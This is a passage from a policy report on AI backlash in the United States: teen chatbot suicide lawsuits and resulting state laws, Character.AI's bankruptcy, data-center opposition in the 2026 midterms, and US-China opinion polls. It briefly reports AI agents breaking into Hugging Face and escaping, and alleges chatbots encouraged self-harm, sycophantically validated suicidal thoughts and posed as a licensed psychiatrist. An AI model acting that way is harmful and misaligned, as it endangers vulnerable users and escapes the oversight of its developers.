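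The intrusions were too mild to be AI disasters in the argument's sense, because they did not dominate national politics. The lack of deaths can't fully explain this, since nobody died at Three Mile Island either. But people near the plant feared for their safety during the accident, and around 140,000 of them left the area. By contrast, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it ended, and the victim was a company that most Americans have never used. An intrusion that shut down hospitals or cut off a city's electricity would test the argument much better.

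## How the teen chatbot lawsuits changed the rules

The suicides of a few teenagers who had confided in chatbots led to binding state law within about a year. By contrast, the White House settled for a voluntary accord after hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The state laws are the clearest case so far of legislation prompted by deaths linked to AI, though none of these deaths was an AI disaster in the argument's sense.

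### The families' allegations

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a service where users create characters and chat with them. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders that year. Garcia alleges that the chatbot drew her son into a sexual attachment and dismissed his references to suicide, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*.

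Two Texas families sued the same companies in December 2024 over alleged harm to their children, neither of whom had died. One mother alleged that a chatbot encouraged her autistic 17-year-old son to hurt himself and suggested that killing his parents was an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The other family alleged that their daughter had encountered sexual content on the service from the age of nine.

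*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, extended the litigation from a companion app to ChatGPT, a general-purpose product with hundreds of millions of users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and took the place of his family and friends. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It also says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

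In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). Batt and Dinçer work for the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two groups that brought the cases. Four suits concern suicides, and in the other three, the plaintiffs are adults who say ChatGPT fed their delusions or damaged their mental health.

In February 2026, a California court assigned twelve of the cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, to a single judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which described eight of them. Five of the eight involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of those five people were adults, although nearly all the rules that followed apply to minors.

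### Whether a chatbot is a product

The families rely mainly on three legal theories. One is defective design, under which a company is liable for building an unsafe product even if it was careful. Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site. Plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases particularly criticise sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, because it can reinforce the thoughts of someone in crisis.

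Failure to warn means the company knew of a danger and did not tell users or parents. Negligence means it did not take reasonable care, for example by releasing a model without enough testing. Four of the November plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI violated a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a court agreed, the violation itself could establish negligence.

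Plaintiffs focus on design partly because two laws protect online companies. The First Amendment protects speech, and a federal law known as Section 230 generally shields websites from liability for what other people post. By criticising how a chatbot works, plaintiffs hope to avoid a dispute over whether the law protects particular sentences. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says Section 230 is highly unlikely to protect AI companies.

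Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. One report's headline, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, overstates the ruling, because Conway left the speech question open.

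The ruling has limited legal force. Conway was one trial judge, and at that stage of a case a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character Technologies and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several of the families' lawsuits, including Garcia's. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed what Conway said about speech.

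OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In the California cases, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service". It made a similar argument in October 2026 when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept this argument, strict liability for a defective product would probably no longer apply, but plaintiffs could still sue for negligence.

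Causation will be hard to prove under any of these theories. Suicide usually has several causes, and a family would have to persuade a jury that a safer chatbot or an adequate warning would probably have prevented the death. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in a chatbot death case.

### From hearings to legislation

Officials began to act before any court could settle these questions. On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots and protect children who use them. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission uses such orders to study an industry, so these did not accuse any company of breaking the law or require it to change a product.

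Five days later, Garcia testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, along with Adam Raine's father and a mother from Texas. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of the month.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking and must say that the chatbot is artificial if a user might reasonably believe it is human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

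On the same day, Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a complete ban on minors' use of such products. California therefore chose the narrower restriction while the parents' testimony was still fresh.

Two weeks later, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the US Senate. It would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, require companies to verify users' ages and create criminal penalties for some harmful chatbots.

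The next day, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and offer them tools for making videos and stories instead, according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* (2025). Until then, teenagers could chat for two hours a day, and that limit would fall over time. The company also promised to add new age checks and fund an independent safety laboratory. No law required Character.AI to go this far, but the threat of more lawsuits and the GUARD Act gave it good reasons to.

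### How the Senate narrowed its bill

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on April 30, 2026, with bereaved parents in the room. Support was unanimous only after senators narrowed the bill, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). They limited age verification to companion chatbots, whereas an earlier version covered AI chatbots generally. They also dropped a proposal to criminalise merely offering a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors, but raised the maximum criminal fine to $250,000 per offence.

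Reports differ on how much of the stricter text remains. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes House and Senate versions that would require every chatbot user to have an age-verified account. It also lists a required reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human, but Newsmax says senators removed that requirement. The difference matters to the wider AI industry because universal age checks would affect adults who use chatbots for work.

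Even the narrower version of the bill has opponents. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, warned that collecting identity documents on a large scale would threaten privacy and innovation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says important definitions remain unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. Unclear definitions could lead companies to block minors from ordinary chatbots as a precaution.

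Congress does not appear to have passed the GUARD Act. One obstacle is that the House and Senate disagree over how strict child-safety law should be. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots after the House passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless".

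States have moved faster. In June 2026, New York's legislature unanimously approved a bill banning companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill still needed the governor's signature. It is stricter than SB 243, so the rules may be tightening as more states act, but it again covers only one kind of product and one age group.

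### States as plaintiffs

State governments have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky did so in January 2026, alleging that the company's chatbots had "preyed on children". Pennsylvania followed in May, alleging that one of them had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. That claim doesn't require proof that the chatbot caused a death.

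OpenAI faces a broader set of cases. Florida sued it in June, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of the eight states' attorneys general were Republicans, so pressure on AI companies does not come only from Democrats, who usually favour regulation.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent. The states may find it easier to prove that OpenAI misled customers than that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide, because they can compare what the company said publicly with what it knew.

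These suits cover more than child safety. The states also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Unlike the child-safety laws, a court order on that claim could affect how OpenAI develops its most advanced models.

In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three new private lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a separate lawsuit that week, a man alleged that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for insufficient evidence.

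### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies, once worth $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The bankruptcy initially looks like the strongest evidence that harm to users can destroy an American AI company.

The company's accounts suggest that it was in trouble anyway. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of the cost of computing power and skilled staff, according to court papers cited in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. Its founders had also left for Google in 2024, before Garcia sued.

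The lawsuits still made Character.AI's position worse. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company settled five cases in 2026, and the remaining investigations and lawsuits would have put off investors who might otherwise have covered its losses. The company said it hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims together.

It is harder to tell whether the deaths drove users away. Character.AI had about 12 million active users when it filed, while news reports in 2025 usually said about 20 million a month. If the two totals are comparable, banning minors can't account for most of the fall, because the company had said they were fewer than 10 percent of its users. But some teenagers had probably lied about their age, the new age checks may have annoyed adults, and users may have moved to other chatbots.

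The service has kept running through the bankruptcy. On December 2, the company announced that a new firm called Smirks and Pangs would buy the app and the business. The price was $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other benefits, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney would pay $20 million to license the technology. More than 40 state attorneys general had objected to the sale process, partly because they feared a buyer could obtain children's chat records. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would not transfer minors' accounts or data. A judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

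Disney had already hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to the Swedish site Realtid's report *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times the price of the licence. Most of the staff therefore went to another American company, and Google had already licensed Character.AI's technology. The loss to American AI leadership was small, especially as Character.AI was not competing to build the most advanced models.

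### Narrow rules for a recognisable group

The teen cases support the domestic-disaster argument's claim that deaths lead quickly to restrictions. California signed its law less than a year after Garcia sued. But the cases weaken the claim that those restrictions would be broad. The new rules covered children's use of companion chatbots, and no legislature responded by limiting the training of large models or business use of AI. California's veto and the Senate's amendments also went against the usual prediction that legislators under pressure pass the harshest rule available.

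Identifiable victims probably helped keep the rules narrow. The parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine could tell Congress what they wanted changed, and American law already protects minors in many ways. But in October 2025, OpenAI said that more than a million people a week sent ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That number suggests that adults in crisis also need safeguards, though it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since any popular service will have many suicidal users. California's suicide procedures are among the few new rules that protect these adults.

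The response to other AI harms may be slower. As Birkland found with oil spills, Congress responds more readily to a disaster when organised groups already have proposals. Parents, lawyers and state attorneys general had spent years campaigning over children's use of social media before they turned to chatbots. The Social Media Victims Law Center helped file the November 2025 cases, and the October 2026 state suits repeat many accusations from the states' litigation against Meta, which ended in a settlement that August. No movement as large existed to take up the Hugging Face break-in.

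The cases have had little visible effect on demand or investment outside Character.AI. OpenAI's reported revenue rose quickly in 2026 while lawsuits against it increased. A large verdict could still change this. If courts decide that general-purpose chatbots are products and juries find them defective, every developer would face the same liability, much as lawsuits over old aircraft affected the whole small-plane industry. Companies might then make models refuse more personal conversations, including some that help people.

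The deaths also created a problem for companies that wanted Congress to block state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise on a ban on such laws because she thought it would endanger state protections for children. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted for the GUARD Act in committee the following year. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules but told them to exempt state laws on child safety.

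The cases don't fully explain the Senate's vote, which came before the Raine lawsuit and the parents' testimony. Many governors and state legislators opposed the ban because it would have taken away their powers. Child safety remained useful to supporters of regulation in the 2026 midterm elections, but according to ynet (2026), an Israeli news site summarising a Politico investigation, they also campaigned on jobs and, above all, data centers.

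Trump's exemption for child-safety laws could even help the industry. With those laws protected, some legislators may be more willing to block other state AI laws, including the California and New York laws on catastrophic risk. The catastrophic-risk laws address the accidents and misuse that Egan and Salvador fear, but bereaved parents aren't campaigning for them.

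## Backlash without a disaster: data centers and the 2026 elections

Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of servers that companies use to train and run AI models, spread across the United States in 2025 and 2026 without a disaster to set it off. By November 2026, candidates for governor and the Senate were campaigning against data centers. Unlike the chatbot laws, this backlash threatened the computing power that the American lead in frontier AI depends on.

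### What residents object to

In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centers, and 65 percent opposed having one built in their community. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the researchers describe the reasons people gave. The most common was damage to the environment (28 percent), followed by quality of life (15 percent), distrust of AI or the industry (13 percent) and utility costs (10 percent).

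Electricity bills were more prominent in the campaign than in that survey, because candidates could tie them to the cost of living. The evidence that data centers raise bills is mixed. Analysts cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) also blamed the cost of modernizing the grid and protecting it from storms and wildfires. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that prices had generally risen less in states where demand grew quickly, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. But the independent monitor of PJM, the power market that includes Ohio, calculated that data centers had added about $9 billion to the cost of generating capacity in a single auction. The effect on a household's bill therefore depends on whether its region has spare power and who pays for new plants and lines.

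Complaints about water are strongest at the local level. Ruddock (2025) writes in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* that a Meta data center reportedly accounts for about 10 percent of daily water use in Newton County, Georgia, where neighbors describe problems with water pressure and quality. She also cites a forecast that American data centers could use as much water as 10 million people by 2030. Ten million people is only about 3 percent of the US population, but data centers could still strain the water supply of a dry county.

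Noise and land use are local problems too. Residents describe a constant low hum. How loud it is depends on the cooling equipment and how far away they live. Amazon has proposed 18 buildings on roughly 600 acres of farmland near Trenton, Ohio.

The complaint about jobs is harder to judge. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* cites an Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimate that data centers supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025. But the Chamber promotes business investment, and its figure includes construction workers, whose jobs end when a site is finished. Residents have better reason to expect tax revenue, unless their government has given up most of it to attract the project.

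### Local bans and the Texas pause

Ruddock counted at least 14 states where towns or counties had paused data center development by December 2025. State governments followed in 2026, when Ohio stopped considering new requests for data center tax exemptions and Oregon paused some permits.

The most surprising change came in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott had called the state the epicentre of AI development in November 2025, but on August 3, 2026, he stopped new data centers from connecting to its power grid and ordered an audit of their power demand, environmental effects and tax breaks. The grid operator was then tracking proposed data centers that would need more than 400 gigawatts, roughly enough to power the US South, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. Developers often apply at several sites before choosing one, so they would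 probably never have built many of these projects.

In September, Abbott also paused new permits during the audit. Critics said the order lacked a clear timeline and did not apply to most of the state's proposed mid-size projects, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits.

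Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the audit a political ploy. She promised to ban all new approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect residents, and she beat him on November 3.

### What the exit polls measured

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, and enough Senate and governor's races to hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 30 governorships. Three of the new governors had supported some form of moratorium on data centers: Hinojosa in Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Amy Acton in Ohio. Republicans had held the governor's office for three decades in Texas and more than two in Georgia.

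In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. CNN's Jake Tapper told Hinojosa that Texas voters opposed data centers in their communities by 75 percent to 25, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026).

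The three networks' figures probably aren't independent evidence. According to CBS News (2025), the research company SSRS ran a single survey for all three in 2025. SSRS also worked on NBC's 2026 poll.

It is also unclear how far the combined 56 percent reflects views on AI. News reports describe the question as being about data centers, AI data centers, or AI and data centers, and a voter afraid of losing a job to AI might answer each version differently. Voters could also name any number of issues as a major factor, and roughly nine in ten named government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). In an NBC poll in October, only 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, the libertarian magazine Reason reports.

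Republicans would probably have lost badly even if nobody had cared about data centers. Voters in the CBS exit poll most often named the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. President Trump's approval rating was 38 percent, on track to be the lowest for any president at a midterm election, and most voters thought the war with Iran was a mistake. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, around four in ten said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

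The evidence from individual races is inconsistent. A Newsweek analysis found that lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). But Trump was the best-known supporter of data centers, so many of those lawmakers may have lost because of their party. The August survey found that opponents of data centers were more likely to favour Democrats even after accounting for partisanship, ideology and demographics, but a single survey can't show whether the issue changed anyone's vote. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out.

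### The local ballot measures

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought, because they dealt with data centers directly. Voters in ten states decided 41 of them on November 3 and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected an extra review of large industrial projects.

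Other counts are higher. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 measures in ten states, and Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) gives at least 50 in 13 states. The lists differ partly in what they include. Mayer Brown's list includes Arkansas, where a vote was due on December 1. Wilmington, Ohio, held four zoning votes that a tracker could count as one. In all the counts, the industry lost nearly everywhere.

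Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. The eleven that proposed bans passed with an average of about 73 percent of the vote. In Piqua, voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data center, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Many of these places had organised campaigns against particular projects, so they were not typical of the country.

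Many of the measures allowed some construction. Most commonly, they limited power demand, usually to 25 megawatts, which permits an ordinary data center but excludes the very large sites AI companies want. One measure in Maine imposed a pause of only 180 days. A Kansas measure was much stricter, imposing a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

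### Whether voters oppose the buildings or the technology

CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose having a data center in their community. Voters who expect AI to help society are more open to one, though people can like AI and still object to a noisy building near their home.

This doesn't show which attitude came first. Distrust of AI could make people less willing to tolerate construction, or a fight over a local project could make them distrust the companies behind it. People who distrust large companies in general might dislike both AI and data centers.

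In an ABC News poll, 72 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities and 66 percent opposed building more anywhere in the country, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). This suggests that the opposition isn't only about location, because the second figure should be much lower if people minded only the noise and traffic near their homes. But someone who blames data centers for higher bills could oppose them nationally without having any view on AI.

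### How much computing power is at risk

Data center and chip stocks fell right after the election. On November 4, shares in the data center companies Core Scientific and Iren dropped about 12 percent, according to The Standard's *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents*. A leading index of chipmakers fell 8 percent the next day, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. AI shares had already been falling because of doubts about whether the industry's spending would pay off, so the election explains only part of the decline.

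Goldman Sachs said temporary halts could affect about 45 percent of planned US data center expansion, though it expected them to be short. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the capacity due to be added in 2028 at risk. Neither figure is a forecast of cancellations, because an affected project might be delayed by only a few months.

The confirmed losses are much smaller. A ban in Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion Amazon data center, according to *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* in Common Dreams, a progressive outlet sympathetic to the campaign. The $2 billion is less than 0.3 percent of what leading American companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Projects already under construction will probably continue. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium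 on New Data-Center Permits* in Energy News Beat.

Developers may also move their projects. Analysts at HSBC said data centers could go from Texas to other states, which would delay them but keep the computing power in the country. Moving abroad would be worse for American leadership, because a foreign government would have authority over the site. After the election, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas, which could discourage such moves but would also leave companies with fewer ways around local bans.

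National Law Review expects existing data centers to become more valuable as local limits make new ones harder to build. Companies that already own plenty of computing power could benefit, while smaller developers that rent it would pay more. The United States might therefore keep its frontier lead, but with fewer companies contributing to it.

### What governors and Congress have proposed

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She can probably extend Abbott's permit pause on her own, but ending tax breaks and giving communities more say will probably require the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate. A majority of state senators have already backed a bill on cooling, water reporting, grid rules and tax breaks. Since Hinojosa wants her moratorium to last only until protections pass, Republicans could shorten it by agreeing to a law quickly.

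Leading and incoming House Democrats called on November 17 for a national moratorium on new AI data centers (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Other proposals would let construction continue at a higher cost. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to get a federal permit and cover the power, water and infrastructure costs of their projects (Edwards, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposes a 10 percent tax on data centers' gross revenue. Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno would tax away the value of any state or local incentives that data centers receive.

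A national moratorium is unlikely while Trump is president, because Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Rules on who pays for electricity have better prospects. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill directing state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Critics had called the bill largely symbolic, since regulators would not have to adopt the standards they considered.

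### Why safety rules would not have prevented this

The fight over data centers is the largest backlash against American AI so far, and it supports the claim that public opposition can restrict the industry without a disaster. But it gives little support to model-safety rules as the remedy, because testing a model for safety doesn't reduce the electricity, water and land it uses. Companies could have done more to prevent the backlash by paying for grid upgrades, disclosing their water use and talking to residents before choosing a site. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, accepted part of this after the Ohio votes when he said companies needed to gain trust before building.

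Safety rules might still have helped a little, since some opponents distrust AI itself. The teen suicides and the Hugging Face break-in may have added to that distrust, though the surveys don't show by how much.

The backlash could also change what happens after an AI disaster, because opponents of data centers now have the organized groups and ready proposals that Birkland considered important. Conserve Ohio, which helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures, is collecting signatures to amend the state constitution to ban large data centers, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). If a disaster happened soon, Congress might therefore turn to a construction moratorium, even though a moratorium would not fix a dangerous model already running.

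## What polls show about Americans, Chinese and AI

When pollsters ask the same questions in both countries, Chinese respondents are far more positive about AI than Americans. This matters to the domestic-disaster argument because a public that already distrusts AI might turn against it more quickly after an accident. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the question, and the difficulty of polling in China probably accounts for some of it.

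### Surveys that cover both countries

The public relations firm Edelman polled people in five countries about AI in October 2025. Its report, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), found that 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. Since November 2023, trust had risen nine points in China and two in the United States.

Enthusiasm is lower than trust in both countries. Edelman reports that 54 percent of Chinese respondents "embrace" the growing use of AI and 10 percent "reject" it, compared with 17 percent and 49 percent of Americans. These labels are stronger than the answers people gave. Respondents chose among "resistant", "hesitant", "comfortable", "enthusiastic" and "passionate", and Edelman counted those who chose "hesitant" as rejecting AI.

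In the polling company Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor, 85 percent of Chinese respondents and 38 percent of Americans said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, according to Malay Mail (2026). The average across all surveyed countries was 55 percent.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In China, 68 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI, well below the 87 percent in Edelman's survey, which used less demanding questions. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people relied on AI's output for decisions and would share the information it needed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI. Even in their survey, only 10 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's risks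 outweighed its benefits.

| Subject | Question | Survey | Sample | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust AI (top four points on a nine-point scale) | Edelman, October 17–27, 2025 | 1,000 people online in each country | 87% | 32% |
| Excitement | Enthusiastic or passionate about the growing use of AI | Same | Same | 54% | 17% |
| Perceived benefit | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos AI Monitor, published June 2026 | 32 countries | 85% | 38% |
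| Perceived benefit | Generative AI will improve most people's work lives rather than worsen them | Edelman, October 17–27, 2025 | 1,000 people online in each country | 71% | 40% |
| Personal loss | People like me will be left behind by generative AI | Same | Same | 26% | 54% |
| Use | Regularly use AI at work | Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 48,340 people online in 47 countries | Over 80% of employees | About half in most North American and European countries |

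### How worried Americans are

American concern about AI began well before the 2026 break-ins. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of respondents said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down.

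| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow or stop AI development | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow or stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 77% |
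| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place within two weeks of each other, so their 22-point difference probably reflects wording more than a change in opinion. Quinnipiac's question implied that nobody had yet evaluated the systems' safety, which makes a pause sound more reasonable. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop, compared with 12 percent in the CBS poll.

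Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that published results by party. But in three of the four, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

These polls don't show how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was commissioned for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about.

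AI was becoming a higher priority, though. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. It rose fastest while the news was full of escaped agents and Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the midterm campaign was also under way, so the cause is uncertain. Many more people, 61 percent, still chose inflation and the cost of living.

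Navigator, a progressive polling project, also found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less. Most Republicans wanted more, as did 57 percent of people who said they loved AI. Since people can want rules for AI without opposing it, support for regulation in a poll is weak evidence of a coming backlash.

### What could exaggerate the gap

Edelman set quotas for age, gender and region in China, but not for education or whether people live in cities. Lack of internet access can't distort the comparison much, because 92 percent of people in China and 93 percent in the United States use the internet, according to World Bank figures that Edelman cites. But people who join online survey panels may still be richer, better educated and more urban than other internet users.

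Figures on AI use suggest that survey results depend on who is included. Gillespie and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of employees in China, India and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, far more than in most rich countries. Yet the Stanford HAI report notes that data on whole populations show more AI use in richer countries. Part of the contrast comes from counting only employees, which leaves out many people in poorer countries. Even among Chinese employees, Edelman found that only 60 percent used AI at least weekly.

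Some evidence also suggests that the sample can't explain the whole gap. In the Melbourne study, differences between countries remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education. In Edelman's poll, at least 86 percent of Chinese respondents in every age group trusted AI. The poorest quarter of the Chinese sample was also less likely than the richest quarter of the American sample to expect AI to leave people like them behind (36 percent versus 47 percent). This income comparison is weaker than it looks, because the poorest quarter of an online panel may not include many poor people.

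Chinese respondents may also hide their doubts about AI. The government promotes AI heavily, and some people may worry that criticising AI would look like criticising official policy. Timur Kuran, the economist who wrote about availability cascades with Cass Sunstein, uses the term "preference falsification" for when people say in public what they think is safe or acceptable and keep their real opinion private.

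Researchers can measure preference falsification with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents several harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the government. The difference between the two groups' average totals estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, and no respondent has to reveal whether they agree with it.

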